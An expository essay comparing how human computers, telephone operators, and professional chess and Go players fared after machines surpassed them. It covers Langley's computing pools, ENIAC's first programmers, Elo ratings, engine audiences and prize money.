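# How professions reorganized after machines surpassed humans at their core skill

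## Three professions and the dates when machines passed them

Human computers were people who did calculations for a living, by hand or with a desk calculator. Electronic machines took over that work between the 1940s and the 1960s. A machine beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Nobody works as a human computer today, but chess and Go still have professionals, a few of them rich. The three occupations are easy to compare because outsiders could measure the core skill. An employer could check a sum and a tournament director could count wins, so historians can say fairly precisely when machines surpassed people. More than ten years have passed since the last of these dates, which is long enough to see how people responded.

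### What a human computer did

"Computer" was a job title before it was the name of a machine. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) dates the occupation to the late nineteenth century, and says both men and women worked in it, in astronomy, ballistics, statistics and the social sciences. It also describes the work at Langley, an American aeronautics laboratory whose computing sections hired hundreds of women from 1935 onwards. During a wind-tunnel test, air pressure moved the liquid in a board of tubes, and a camera photographed the levels. A computer copied the levels from the film onto a worksheet. She then did the calculations with a slide rule or a desk machine that could multiply and take square roots, and plotted the results. After a check for accuracy, the sheets went back to the engineers, who used them to design the next test.

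The engineers had once done all this themselves. According to a 1942 report, the computers finished more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day. Applicants took the Civil Service examination, and most had a bachelor's degree. In the 1940s, salaries ranged from $1,440 a year for a junior computer to $3,200 for a chief computer.

The US Army's human computers worked on firing tables. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* describes a firing table as a small booklet attached to a gun, in which soldiers looked up the right angle for a given distance, allowing for wind, temperature and the type of ground under the gun. The computers had to calculate many shell paths to fill in each table. Moye (1996), an Army historian, reports in *ENIAC* that a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours for a single 60-second trajectory. The University of Pennsylvania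 gives 12 hours, and the American Physical Society gives up to 40.

### How chess and Go players qualify and earn

The nearest thing chess has to a professional qualification is the title of grandmaster, which the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), awards for life. Under the rules that took effect in January 2024, a candidate usually has to reach a rating of 2500 at some point (ratings measure playing strength and are explained below) and collect "norms". A norm is a tournament result at the level of a 2600-rated player, against opponents whose ratings average at least 2380 and at least a third of whom are grandmasters. Together, the norms must cover at least 27 games. Results in a few championships earn the title directly.

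In *On chess and mathematics*, Olle Häggström (2026), a mathematician and Swedish national chess master, repeats the common estimate that only a double-digit number of players earn a decent income from prize money and appearance fees. Several thousand more get by on some mixture of prizes, coaching and writing. Nobody seems to have a firm count.

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and compete for territory. Professionals need a licence, and national associations in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grant almost all of them. Players start competing for licences in childhood. Japan's apprentices are mostly adolescents, who have to choose between continuing with Go and going to university, and only a handful turn professional each year. Professional ranks run from 1 dan to 9 dan, and players never lose rank, even if they get worse.

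Go professionals receive a fee for each game, bonuses for winning, and money for teaching. The large sums come from corporate sponsors. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) counts more than ten major tournaments a year in each of the four countries. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun pays the winner of its Kisei tournament about $413,000, and in 2020 the Japanese player Iyama Yuta won $1,179,456 in all.

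### When the machines pulled ahead

Desk calculators had made human computers faster without replacing them. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs compared a clerk adding long columns by hand with the same clerk using a Burroughs machine, and found the clerk about six times as fast with the machine (reproduced in Nordhaus, 2007, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*). Burroughs was testing its own product, so the true figure may be lower. Desk calculators still needed a person to key in the numbers and carry each result to the next step.

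ENIAC, the electronic computer that the Army unveiled in February 1946, calculated a trajectory in 30 seconds. By Moye's figures, that was 2,400 times as fast as a person with a desk calculator. Estimates of the human time vary, so the factor could range from 1,440 to 4,800. Nordhaus, who measures computing performance from pencil and paper onwards, also finds a major break in the trend around World War II.

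It is harder to date when ENIAC became cheaper than human computers, but a rough calculation suggests that it recovered its cost. The Army's spending on ENIAC grew from an initial $61,700 to $486,804, enough to pay a junior computer at Langley for about 338 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, a machine 2,400 times as fast as a person would do that much work in less than 300 hours. The real break-even point came later, because this estimate ignores electricity, the staff, and the time they spent setting switches and cables for each new problem. But ENIAC ran for 80,223 hours between 1948 and 1955, so the estimate could be many times too low without changing the conclusion.

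People took longer to trust the machines. According to the encyclopedia entry *Demonstrations of Computing Power*, two women spent a year with desk calculators working through a problem that ENIAC had solved in an hour, to make sure its answers were correct. The entry is only a few sentences long, but its numbers are plausible. Two people working for a year put in about 4,000 hours, and a ratio of 4,000 to 1 is within the range for trajectories.

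No single date marks the end of human computing. Langley's parent agency acquired an electronic computer in 1947, but the laboratory was still hiring people with the job title "computer" in 1967.

The symbolic date for chess is 1997, but 2006 is a safer one for the claim that no human could keep up. Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, lost a six-game match to the world champion Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5. A one-point margin over six games does not show much superiority, and Häggström calls the machine of that time only "narrowly" superhuman. Three matches between leading players and computers in 2002 and 2003 were drawn. Programs on ordinary desktop computers then won decisively in 2005 and 2006, the second time against the reigning champion Vladimir Kramnik, and no major matches followed.

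In Go the change was abrupt. Before 2016 programs played at amateur level, and professionals did not believe that one would ever beat them. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, expected to win all five games of his match against Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, but he lost 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, puts the audience at over 200 million. He leads DeepMind, so he has a stake in the story, but his best-known detail is how professional commentators reacted to AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. They at first took it for a mistake, and about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where the program needed it.

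In both Go and chess, professionals lost to a machine before they could use one of the same strength themselves. Throughout 2016 Go professionals could read a scientific article about AlphaGo but could not use the program. The first publicly available program at least as strong as the best humans was Leela, after an update in February 2017, so Choi and colleagues use that month as their dividing line when they look for changes in how professionals play. A stronger related program, Leela Zero, followed a few months later. The wait was longer in chess, since Deep Blue was a specialised machine and several years passed before programs for ordinary computers reached the same standard.

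### Engines, evaluations and opening theory

An engine is a program that plays chess or Go and rates positions. It looks ahead through its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, gives the positions it reaches a number called an evaluation, and picks the move with the best outcome against the best replies. Chess engines traditionally express evaluations in pawns, so +1.0 once meant an advantage worth one pawn. In current versions of Stockfish, a free chess engine, +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances with a draw almost certain. Go engines usually give a percentage win rate for each candidate move, and some also give a lead in points. The percentages assume a particular opponent. Stockfish's developers derived theirs from games Stockfish played against itself, so an evaluation of +1.0 does not literally give a club player a 50% chance of beating another club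 player, and a player with a negative evaluation can easily beat a weak opponent.

Much of what players take from engines is about the start of the game. Opening theory consists of worked-out sequences that players learn in advance so that they do not have to find good early moves during play. In Go, the local corner sequences are called joseki, and professionals tend to depart from the standard patterns after about thirty moves.

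### How ratings measure the gap

Both games use the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score of the weaker one:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the gap is 400 points, the power of ten is 10, and E is 1/11, or 9%. At 800 points, the power of ten is 100, and E is 1/101, or 1%. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) use a conversion table that departs slightly from the formula when the gap is large.

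| Rating gap | Weaker side's expected score, by the formula | In FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 36% | 36% |
| 200 | 24% | 24% |
| 400 | 9% | 8% |
| 800 | 1% | 0% |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is higher than the chance of winning when draws are possible. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the example of a player rated 2500 playing White against one rated 2300. White wins 69.3% of such games, draws 17.3% and loses 13.4%, for an average score of 0.78. The formula predicts 0.76 for the stronger player, and the difference is about what one would expect from the advantage of moving first.

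Chess ratings are calculated entirely from results. After each game, a player gains or loses points in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score, so a rating has meaning only relative to the other people or programs on the same list. Stockfish is rated above 4000 on some lists, and Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2882, but the gap between the two ratings can't be used to calculate an expected score because they come from separate groups that almost never play each other. Stockfish's developers point out that a human would have to play the engine long enough to collect at least a handful of wins and draws before anyone could place it on the human scale.

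The human and engine rating scales also behave differently. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg (2020) tested the Elo formula on about 2.1 million games between people and nearly 100,000 between engines. When the rating gap was large, the weaker side scored a little better than the formula predicts in games between people, but worse than it predicts in games between engines.

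Go ratings need the same care. Choi and colleagues put the older programs under 2000, the best humans at around 3800 and the new programs far above 4000, and conclude that even top professionals have no chance. The conclusion is surely right, but these ratings apply only to Go, so the gap between 3800 and Carlsen's chess rating of 2882 doesn't show that the best Go player is more skilled than he is.

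### Who wants a person to do the work

Human computing was instrumental work, meaning that its buyers wanted the result and did not mind who or what produced it. A gunner needed the right angle, and a correct table from ENIAC was as good as one from a person. A chess match is performance work, where the buyer wants a person to do it. Engines play far better than grandmasters, yet Häggström observes that fans follow the grandmasters as keenly as ever and hardly care how the engines score against each other. He thinks this is why chess has survived, but he doubts that mathematics is protected in the same way, because society pays for mathematics mainly to use the results.

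The reasons for building the machines fit this distinction. The Army paid for ENIAC because its human computers, even with mechanical help, could not keep up with requests for about six new tables a day. Nobody in professional Go had asked for AlphaGo. DeepMind chose the game for its complexity, and Leela's developer wanted to learn how the underlying technique worked.

One person can sell both kinds of work. A grandmaster does performance work at a tournament and instrumental work when another player pays them to look for new opening ideas, though that player could use a free engine instead. Coaching probably falls in between, since pupils want to improve but may also want a human teacher.

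Being surpassed by machines can change several aspects of an occupation, including employment, training and status, and these need not change together. Employment is how many people still earn a living from the skill, and who pays them. Training is how newcomers learn the skill, which may now mean learning from the machine. Status includes rank, pay and whose opinion counts. Status can fall while employment holds up, for instance if spectators keep paying to watch players whose opinions about the game they no longer need.

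Reliance on machine judgement concerns when, and on what grounds, people accept a machine's answer. Two people with desk calculators could still redo ENIAC's problem, given a year. Chess players mostly have no such independent check, and Häggström writes that for most practical purposes they treat engine evaluations as the truth about a position. After a tournament game, opponents used to argue about where it had turned, but many now just look at the engine.

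## How human computing turned into programming and engineering

The job of human computer disappeared slowly enough for some of the people doing it to move into new work. At Langley, the job lasted from 1935 to about 1970. Managers moved calculation from engineers to a pool of women, then spread the pool among the research divisions as it grew. After electronic machines arrived, computing staff learned to program them, and the job title eventually went out of use. The best-known of these women became programmers and engineers, but it is much less clear what happened to the rest.

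### Taking calculation away from the engineers

Before the Second World War, young engineers just out of college did most engineering calculations as part of their training, according to a Labor Department bulletin quoted in *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999).

In September 1935, Virginia Tucker, a former high school teacher with a degree in mathematics, joined four other women in Langley's new central computing pool. An April 1942 memorandum from Langley's parent agency, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA, which became NASA in 1958), gives the reasoning for the pool. Engineers felt that repetitive calculation wasted their education, and they admitted that the women did it faster and more accurately. The agency thought the engineers' freed time was worth more than any extra cost in computers' salaries.

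During the war, Langley's workforce grew from 940 in 1941 to 3,220 in 1945, and recruiters, including Tucker, toured colleges looking for women who could compute. McLennan and Gainer report that her department had trained about 400 by 1946. Fewer were at work at any one time (75 in 1942).

Langley kept the central pool but also set up computing sections in its main wind tunnels and research divisions. This probably mattered later because a computer attached to a wind tunnel could work with the same engineers and kind of data for years. Some computers came to know their subject well enough to write about it. Helen Willey edited a handbook on processing data from the eight-foot transonic tunnel, and several others co-wrote research reports with engineers.

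The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, which produced the firing tables, recruited about 200 women during the war for work that men had done in the First World War. One of them was Kathleen McNulty, who had graduated in mathematics in 1942 and had never heard of numerical integration. She learned to calculate a shell's position at every tenth of a second of its flight. Each position took about fifteen multiplications and a square root. The shell began to wobble as it slowed to the speed of sound, and she might then have to shorten the interval to a hundredth of a second. Every four lines she checked her figures with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for approximating an integral.

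The Mathematical Tables Project in New York divided the work much more finely. The Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency, set it up in 1938 to give unemployed people indoor work. David Alan Grier, a historian of computing, tells its story in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an essay for the Mathematical Association of America. The project's mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, had a doctorate from Cornell and had been keeping the books for a hat store. With 12 mathematicians, she ran a staff of 450 computers, most of whom knew little mathematics. (The Christian Science Monitor puts the number of computers in 1940 at just over 300, half of them working with pencil and paper.) Her group searched the scientific literature for methods, turned them into worksheets that anyone careful could follow, and devised checks on the finished tables.

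During the war Blanch also had to remove every clue to the purpose of a secret calculation, including the units. Her computers could therefore do their job properly without knowing what problem they were solving, whereas a computer in Langley's wind tunnels usually knew a good deal about the problem.

Grier's essay also counts Langley's computing office among the project's descendants. The office can't have originated with the project, because it was three years older, but the laboratory may have borrowed methods from the project later.

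### Pay, grade and race

The Civil Service put Langley's computers in its "subprofessional" grades and junior engineers in its "professional" ones. A junior computer started on $1,440 a year and a junior engineer on $2,600, about 80% more. Many former computers said in interviews that Langley often hired men with qualifications like theirs as junior engineers. A chief computer, at the top of the computers' scale, earned only $600 more than a starting junior engineer.

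Computing paid well compared with the other jobs open to these women. Rowena Becker earned $550 a year teaching in North Carolina before she came to Langley in 1942, and the lowest computing grade paid more than two and a half times that. Langley also let women stay on after they married and had children, which few employers did.

The Army also classified McNulty's job as subprofessional, along with that of Lila Todd, who supervised computers. Light argues that the grade reflected who did the work rather than how hard it was. The women were solving nonlinear differential equations in several variables, which supports her argument.

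Black women faced further barriers. Langley began to recruit Black graduates in the 1940s and put them in a separate section, the West Area Computers. They did the same work as the white computers but had to use separate cafeteria tables and restrooms. Miriam Mann already had a chemistry degree when she applied in 1943, but Langley required her to take a chemistry course before she could start, as it did all its "colored" computers. Another woman accepted a job in the chemistry division but ended up in West Computing because the division did not employ African Americans in that job. The sections became more mixed after the first several years.

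### From computing plans to programs

An electronic computer could do the arithmetic, but a person still had to break the problem into ordered steps. Any large computing office already had people who did this, and they called it planning. According to Grier, in an interview for Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005), the word "programming" did not replace "planning" until the 1950s.

Grier also tells a story about how John von Neumann, a mathematician who did much to shape the design of early computers, saw the connection. During the war, von Neumann visited a British naval computing group run by John Todd. On the train back to London, the two men sketched out a problem on paper and realised that solving it required strict instructions and no judgement. The story may have been embellished over sixty years, but it accurately describes Blanch's worksheets, which were programs that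 people carried out.

ENIAC's first programmers came straight from the computing staff. In 1945 Herman Goldstine, the Army's liaison officer on the project, picked six of the best human computers to learn to program the machine: McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Ruth Lichterman, Elizabeth Snyder and Marlyn Wescoff. There was no manual, and McNulty recalled that somebody gave them a stack of wiring diagrams and told them to figure out how the machine worked, and then how to program it. They crawled around inside the frame looking for burnt-out tubes and bad connections. Jennings thought that because they knew both the mathematics and the machine, they could find a fault at least as well as the engineers. Light concludes that mechanisation made their work more skilled, which seems right for these six. But they were about 3% of the Army's human computers, and Goldstine had chosen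 them for their ability.

People still had plenty of work to do setting up problems on ENIAC and handling its data. *Hidden Figures No Longer* (Evans, 2017) reports that setting up a problem took a day or two, so the machine would have saved very little time on a single trajectory, which took a person about 20 hours. It saved time when the Army wanted many similar trajectories from one setup, as a firing table requires. For ENIAC's first large job, a test of a thermonuclear weapon design, two physicists from Los Alamos wrote out the problem on huge sheets of paper and the women put it into the machine. The job took a million punched cards. ENIAC could store so little that the women had to print intermediate results, punch them onto new cards and feed them back in.

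The project's leaders had expected programming to be clerical work, and outsiders hardly noticed that anyone was doing it. When the Army showed ENIAC to the press in February 1946, the *New York Times* reported that it had solved in 15 seconds a problem that would take "a trained man" several weeks, though almost all the human computers the laboratory had hired were women. The 15 seconds did not include the time the women who programmed ENIAC had spent on setup, and none of the War Department's press releases mentioned them.

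At Langley the change was more gradual. NACA acquired a Bell computer in 1947, and a computing group under Sara Bullock programmed it with punched tape to solve equations for flight near the speed of sound. Other human computers continued to use slide rules and desk calculators and took up programming later. For two decades Langley employed people who computed by hand, people who programmed, and people who did both.

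### Who moved up

The first big loss of human computing jobs came when the war ended and the government dropped most of its wartime research projects. Many of the remaining mathematical jobs went to men leaving military service. Light reports that by 1946 male veterans had taken most of the open computing posts at the National Bureau of Standards. There were hardly any electronic computers then, so automation had little to do with women losing this work. This is one reason it is so hard to work out what happened to the wartime human computers.

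Most of ENIAC's first programmers did not stay with it for long. Bilas, McNulty and Snyder stayed briefly after the machine moved to the Army's proving ground in Maryland in 1947, and Lichterman stayed for two years. Snyder, under her married name, Holberton, went on to program UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, and helped write the programming language COBOL.

The women now famous as human computers worked at Langley. Dorothy Vaughan, a former teacher, joined in 1943 and became head of West Computing in 1949, which made her NACA's first African American manager. As demand for hand calculation fell, she and her staff risked losing their jobs. She moved to a new division that worked with electronic computers, became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN, and stayed until she retired in 1971.

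Katherine Johnson joined Langley in 1953 and spent only a few weeks in West Computing before Langley assigned her to its Flight Research Division. There she worked with engineers on particular aircraft and later on spacecraft. She and the engineer Ted Skopinski wrote a report, begun in 1960, that set out the equations for an orbital flight and its landing position. She was one of the first women in the division to get credit as an author.

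When Christine Darden arrived in 1967, programming was already part of a human computer's job, and she had studied it at college. After five years of computing and programming without promotion, she transferred to research on sonic booms. According to The World's *These black women were the mathematicians behind American spaceflight* (2016), her first task as an engineer was to write a program to help design quieter supersonic aircraft, and she used the program for about 15 years. She also earned a doctorate in engineering, but her daily work seems to have changed less than her title and grade.

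Qualifications helped, but they were harder for some people to get than for others. Mary Jackson became NASA's first African American woman engineer in 1958, after fighting for permission to take the classes she needed at a school that did not admit Black students. She struggled for years to get promoted further, then left engineering to manage Langley's programme for women employees, where she could help others advance.

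These careers are a biased sample because writers chose them for being remarkable. A woman who computed for four years and then left, willingly or not, is unlikely to have a biography. The careers of the four Langley women show that moving up was possible, even for people whom the laboratory segregated, but not how often it happened.

### John Glenn asks for a second opinion

Before John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth in 1962, he asked Johnson to recheck the trajectory an electronic computer had calculated. Evans writes that NASA's staff still did not fully trust the machines in the mid-1960s.

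The request was reasonable because Johnson had worked on the equations for orbital flight herself and could redo the calculation without relying on the machine. The job was also small enough to finish before the launch. But if the machine was using the same equations, a mistake in them would have shown up in both answers, so agreement could only confirm the arithmetic.

Checking electronic computers' results by hand could not last as an occupation. The machines became faster and more reliable, and people could have rechecked only a tiny fraction of their output. The IBM 7090, which NASA used at the time, did 229,000 additions a second.

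### Nobody counted what happened to the rest

No historian appears to have counted how many human computers retrained, moved to other work or lost their jobs. There isn't even a list of the women who worked as computers at NACA and NASA, though The Human Computer Project has been trying to compile one.

The closest thing to a count covers one small site in California's Mojave desert, where Langley began sending staff in 1946 to test high-speed aircraft and which later became NASA's Dryden centre. Sheryll Goecke Powers, an engineer there from the 1960s onwards, pieced together the history of the site's women from old photographs, organisation charts and colleagues' memories. Her paper, *A Biased Historical Perspective of Women in the Engineering Field at Dryden* (Powers, 1994), found that at least 23 human computers had worked there between 1949 and 1957, and that 12 computers co-authored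 technical reports in those years. After digital computers arrived in the 1960s, three of the remaining human computers became engineers, and a fourth became head of the programming and data processing branch. The others eventually quit, retired or moved to other jobs.

The 23 worked there in an earlier period, and nobody knows how many were still there when the machines arrived, so dividing four by 23 does not give a success rate.

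Powers also reports that, contrary to the usual story, most of Dryden's computers did not become its programmers. The site hired college graduates to write the programs, and the women who had read the film and done the calculations ran those programs. Dryden's hiring of computers may explain this. The first computers came from Langley with mathematics degrees and worked almost as junior engineers. From the mid-1950s the site mostly hired local women without degrees and gave them more routine tasks, and the computers no longer wrote reports with the engineers. A degree was not strictly necessary, since one of the three computers who became engineers did not have one, but by then few were doing work that would have prepared them for the move.

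### What happened to telephone operators

American telephone operators are the best comparison among automated occupations with good data. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened when AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced operators with mechanical switches. An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. With a dial telephone, callers could make local connections themselves. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the switchover took only minutes and eliminated most of the local operators' jobs.

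In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. Since up to 40% of operators left every year, a much larger share did the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross used company records and thousands of newspaper articles to find out when each city switched. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They used the censuses from 1910 to 1940 to compare how young women's employment changed in cities that switched and in cities that had not.

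After a switchover, the number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50% to 80%. Yet young women as a whole were about as likely to have a job as before. They were working elsewhere, mainly in offices and restaurants:

| Occupation | Change in share of working women aged 16 to 25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 |
| Waitress | +0.81 |
| Typist or secretary | +0.52 |
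| Beautician | +0.12 |
| Office machine operator | +0.05 |

The finding that overall employment held up is less precise than it sounds. Operator jobs fell by 0.66 percentage points as a share of all women aged 16 to 25, employed or not. The estimated change in total employment was +0.03 points, with a margin of error of more than 0.8 points in either direction, so the data cannot quite rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The growth in other occupations makes that unlikely. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no significant fall in local wages, although the new mix of jobs paid slightly less.

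Women who were already operators did worse. They were hard to trace because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They then compared these operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those whose city had not, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The switch made women who still had jobs about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Very few found other work in the telephone industry. A 1933 government survey gives some idea of the first year. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, the telephone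 company had taken back 18 and other employers had hired 33, many of them after a period of unemployment and at lower pay.

If human computing followed the same pattern, young women who would once have become computers found other work, and the harm fell on women who had already spent years in the job. That is plausible, but the human computers may have fared better, because many had degrees and they had far more warning. At Langley, hand calculation and electronic machines existed side by side for twenty years.

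### Why there was somewhere to go

Langley's computers also had an employer that kept needing more calculation, first for research on supersonic flight after the war and then for the space programme. The desert test site had 14 people at the end of 1946 and, according to Powers's later monograph for NASA, 669 civil servants in 1965. A machine that does a thousand times as much arithmetic as a person will still leave work for people if its owners find enough new problems for it, as they did here. AT&T's telephone traffic was growing too, but each extra local call on a dial system needed no operator.

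The other reason is that the machines created a task for which computing by hand was good preparation. Goldstine recalled that once engineers could build a computer, programming it became the bottleneck. A programmer had to know how to turn an equation into a sequence of steps, how small to make each step, and how to recognize a wrong answer. McNulty had learned all this by calculating shell trajectories. Mechanical switching did create jobs for technicians, but connecting calls by hand was poor training for those jobs, and the companies mostly hired men to do them.

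Of these explanations, growing demand is easier to support because it is directly visible in staff numbers. The evidence for the value of computing experience comes mainly from people who made the move successfully. At Dryden, experience with routine calculation was not enough and the site preferred to hire graduates, which suggests that the value of experience had limits. Blanch's computers, who used worksheets and had little mathematical training, were probably in an even weaker position. The later careers that Grier describes are those of the people who planned the work, including Blanch, who became a senior scientist for the Air Force and studied supersonic flow.

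Staff turnover may also have made the change look smoother than it was. At Dryden, most women who married seem to have left soon afterwards, so managers could shrink the computing staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who left. This meant fewer openings for the next group of applicants. Women also lost their early advantage in programming, which Light notes had become a man's job by the time its status had risen.

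## Why chess and Go still pay human players

Langley could move its calculations to a machine because the engineers only needed the numbers, but a chess organiser who replaced the players with engines would lose most of the audience. In November 2026 the world champion, Gukesh D, began defending his title in Switzerland against Javokhir Sindarov, and anyone following on a phone could run a free engine that would beat either player. Lichess' *2026 World Chess Championship Preview* (2026) still calls the title the most prestigious in chess. Much of the preview is about Gukesh's form. He won the title in December 2024 and tied for first in his next tournament, but in 2026 he came last or tied for last in three events before doing better at the Olympiad. Fans can wonder whether the pressure affected his play, which they can't do with an engine like Stockfish.

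### Why people watch

Häggström's example of what chess fans enjoy is seeing how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura reacts when Magnus Carlsen unexpectedly sacrifices a pawn, and imagining what he is thinking. Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean Go commentator, explained to Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review why games between programs bore people. He finds them too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting. (Kim's article also appears under the name of Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*.)

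Engine chess has other drawbacks as entertainment. The best engines would draw every game from the normal starting position, according to *Strongest Chess Engines Play Out Tense Positions From Candidates In CCC* (2024), so organisers make them start from openings that favour one side. The winner is also easy to guess, because Stockfish has now won the Top Chess Engine Championship twelve seasons in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Perhaps fans avoid engine chess because it is predictable and hard to follow, and would watch machines that played more entertaining games.

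Other events suggest that audiences care more about who is playing than about the quality of play. In 2024 the streamer IShowSpeed played the boxer Manny Pacquiao at chess. Dexerto's *Hikaru & GothamChess stunned as IShowSpeed vs Pacquiao breaks chess stream record* (2024) quotes Nakamura as saying that more than 250,000 people watched, and adding sarcastically that nobody wanted to see "random Grandmasters who have wasted their entire lives". Go fans don't mind watching a machine play, as long as its opponent is human. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse, who says that casual games between professionals and the engine FineArt are quite popular online.

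Many chess fans also play, and they have reasons to want human opponents. Games against engines became less fun and less instructive as the engines grew stronger, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Weakening the engine does not solve the problem. The paper limited how far ahead Stockfish could search and measured how often it chose the move a person had played. Stockfish matched people more often when it searched one move deep than when it searched five, and most often at fifteen. An engine can therefore win and lose about as often as a club player without playing like one. Häggström considers only correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, to be dead in spirit.

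### Audiences for people and for engines

Play Magnus Group's *Record Viewership for Chess as Magnus Carlsen Wins FIDE World Championship* (2021) reports that the year's title match peaked at 613,000 simultaneous viewers, up from 260,000 in 2018. The company ran one of the channels and had reason to publicise the record, but Statista's *Most popular live-streamed chess events worldwide as of April 2024* (2024), which uses data from the tracking site Chess Watch, gives the same figure for 2021.

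Estimates of peak viewership differ more for the 2024 Candidates tournament, which chose the next challenger for the world title. Dexerto reports 337,656 viewers, while Stream Hatchet's *Chess Streaming Proves Its Staying Power with the Candidates Tournament 2024* (2024) gives 215,000. The two probably counted different sets of channels.

| Event | Peak simultaneous viewers | Source |
|---|---|---|
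| World Championship, 2018 | 260,000 | Play Magnus Group |
| World Championship, 2021 | 613,000 | Play Magnus Group, Statista |
| World Championship, 2023 | 572,000 | Statista |
| Candidates, 2024 | 215,000 to 337,656 | Stream Hatchet, Dexerto |

Audience figures for engine events are harder to compare because organisers count viewers differently. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 10 with record breaking viewership* reports that about 229,000 users looked in at some point during the 24-day first stage, 83% more than in the previous season. Even that cumulative total is smaller than the number of people watching the 2018 title match at its peak. People spent 12.6 million hours watching the 2021 match, and each of the 229,000 TCEC users would have had to watch for 55 hours to equal that.

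Chessdom expected the audience to double in the second stage and grow again in the final. It also thought the event rivalled the top human invitational tournaments, though it admitted that nobody can define an online "user" precisely. The comparison could be true of the smaller invitationals.

Engine tournaments would still be useful if nobody watched them live. *Computer Chess Championship*, an explanation of Chess.com's engine event, says that the games give programmers data for improving their engines and contain countless lessons for human players.

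In March 2021, the largest audience of all watched the Indonesian player Irene Sukandar play Dadang Subur, an online player she suspected of cheating and wanted to expose. ChessTech's *Most watched top game* (2021) reports that 1.25 million people watched. Neither player was close to contending for the world title, but viewers had a personal dispute to follow.

### The pandemic, streaming and a television series

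It is hard to credit engines with the recent growth of chess, because most of it came long after machines overtook human players. Kramnik lost to a desktop program in 2006, and the boom began in 2020. That year lockdowns moved tournaments online, and Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy. *Chess is having a moment on Twitch* credits both for the game's new popularity on the streaming site. One event there with popular Minecraft streamers drew over 91,000 simultaneous viewers, then a record for a single chess stream. Chess.com gained more than 700,000 members in March 2020, which Front Office Sports attributes partly to the company's partnership with Twitch, begun in 2017. Play Magnus Group also attributed its record audience to online tournaments and the Netflix series.

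Part of the boom lasted. The 2023 title match took place after the lockdowns and without Carlsen, yet its peak audience was only 7% smaller than the 2021 match's. Fewer of the viewers drawn by celebrities stayed. Chess on Twitch reached 370,111 simultaneous viewers in 2021, around the time of an amateur tournament for popular streamers, but *Exploring the Surprising Rise of Chess Esports* reports that viewership soon dropped and had not passed that record since.

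Membership figures are a poor guide to how many people play chess, because they include people who joined and never came back. *How AI Transformed Chess*, an unsigned compilation, reports that Chess.com grew from 20 million members in 2017 to 150 million in 2024 and 250 million in February 2026. It also reports that 17 million people used the site on its busiest day in 2024, about one member in nine.

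The growth of chess shows that millions of people will take up a game, and watch others play it, more than a decade after machines became better at it. It doesn't prove that engines did chess no harm, since the audience might have grown even faster without them.

The effect on Go is harder to isolate because the pandemic arrived only four years after AlphaGo. In *8 years later*, an essay on Google's own blog, Lee (2024) writes that Go became even more popular in Korea after his match, but he gives no figures. A surge of interest after one famous match would also be weak evidence of long-run popularity. If a game's followers are getting old, it will lose them regardless of engines, so separating the effects of aging and engines would require yearly counts of followers by age, starting well before 2016.

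### Where the money goes

Häggström repeats an estimate that only a double-digit number of chess players now live well on prizes and fees. The estimate covers only the present, so it can't show whether there were more of them before 1997. Counts of titled players can't show this either, because they include people who stopped competing long ago. Choi and colleagues give a more useful count for Go, of 1,242 professionals who played in major games between 2015 and 2019, but it combines the years before and after AlphaGo and so can't show a change.

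Top Go tournaments still paid large prizes after machines surpassed human players. Choi and colleagues report that Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who now leads the world rankings, won $920,754 in 2020. They also list the Nongshim Cup, which pays $450,000 to the winning national team, and the Ing Cup, held every four years, which pays its winner $400,000. They give the first prize in Japan's Kisei tournament as 4.5 million yen, or $413,000, but the yen figure is probably missing a zero, since $413,000 was about 45 million yen at the 2021 exchange rate of about 109 yen to the dollar.

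Prize money from sponsors may fall slowly when the public loses interest. The Yomiuri Shimbun, which has sponsored the Kisei tournament since 1977, could keep paying for years after the audience began to shrink, or withdraw for its own reasons while the audience was growing. League pay and enrolment at Go schools would better show how ordinary professionals are doing and whether parents still think the career is worth a child's time.

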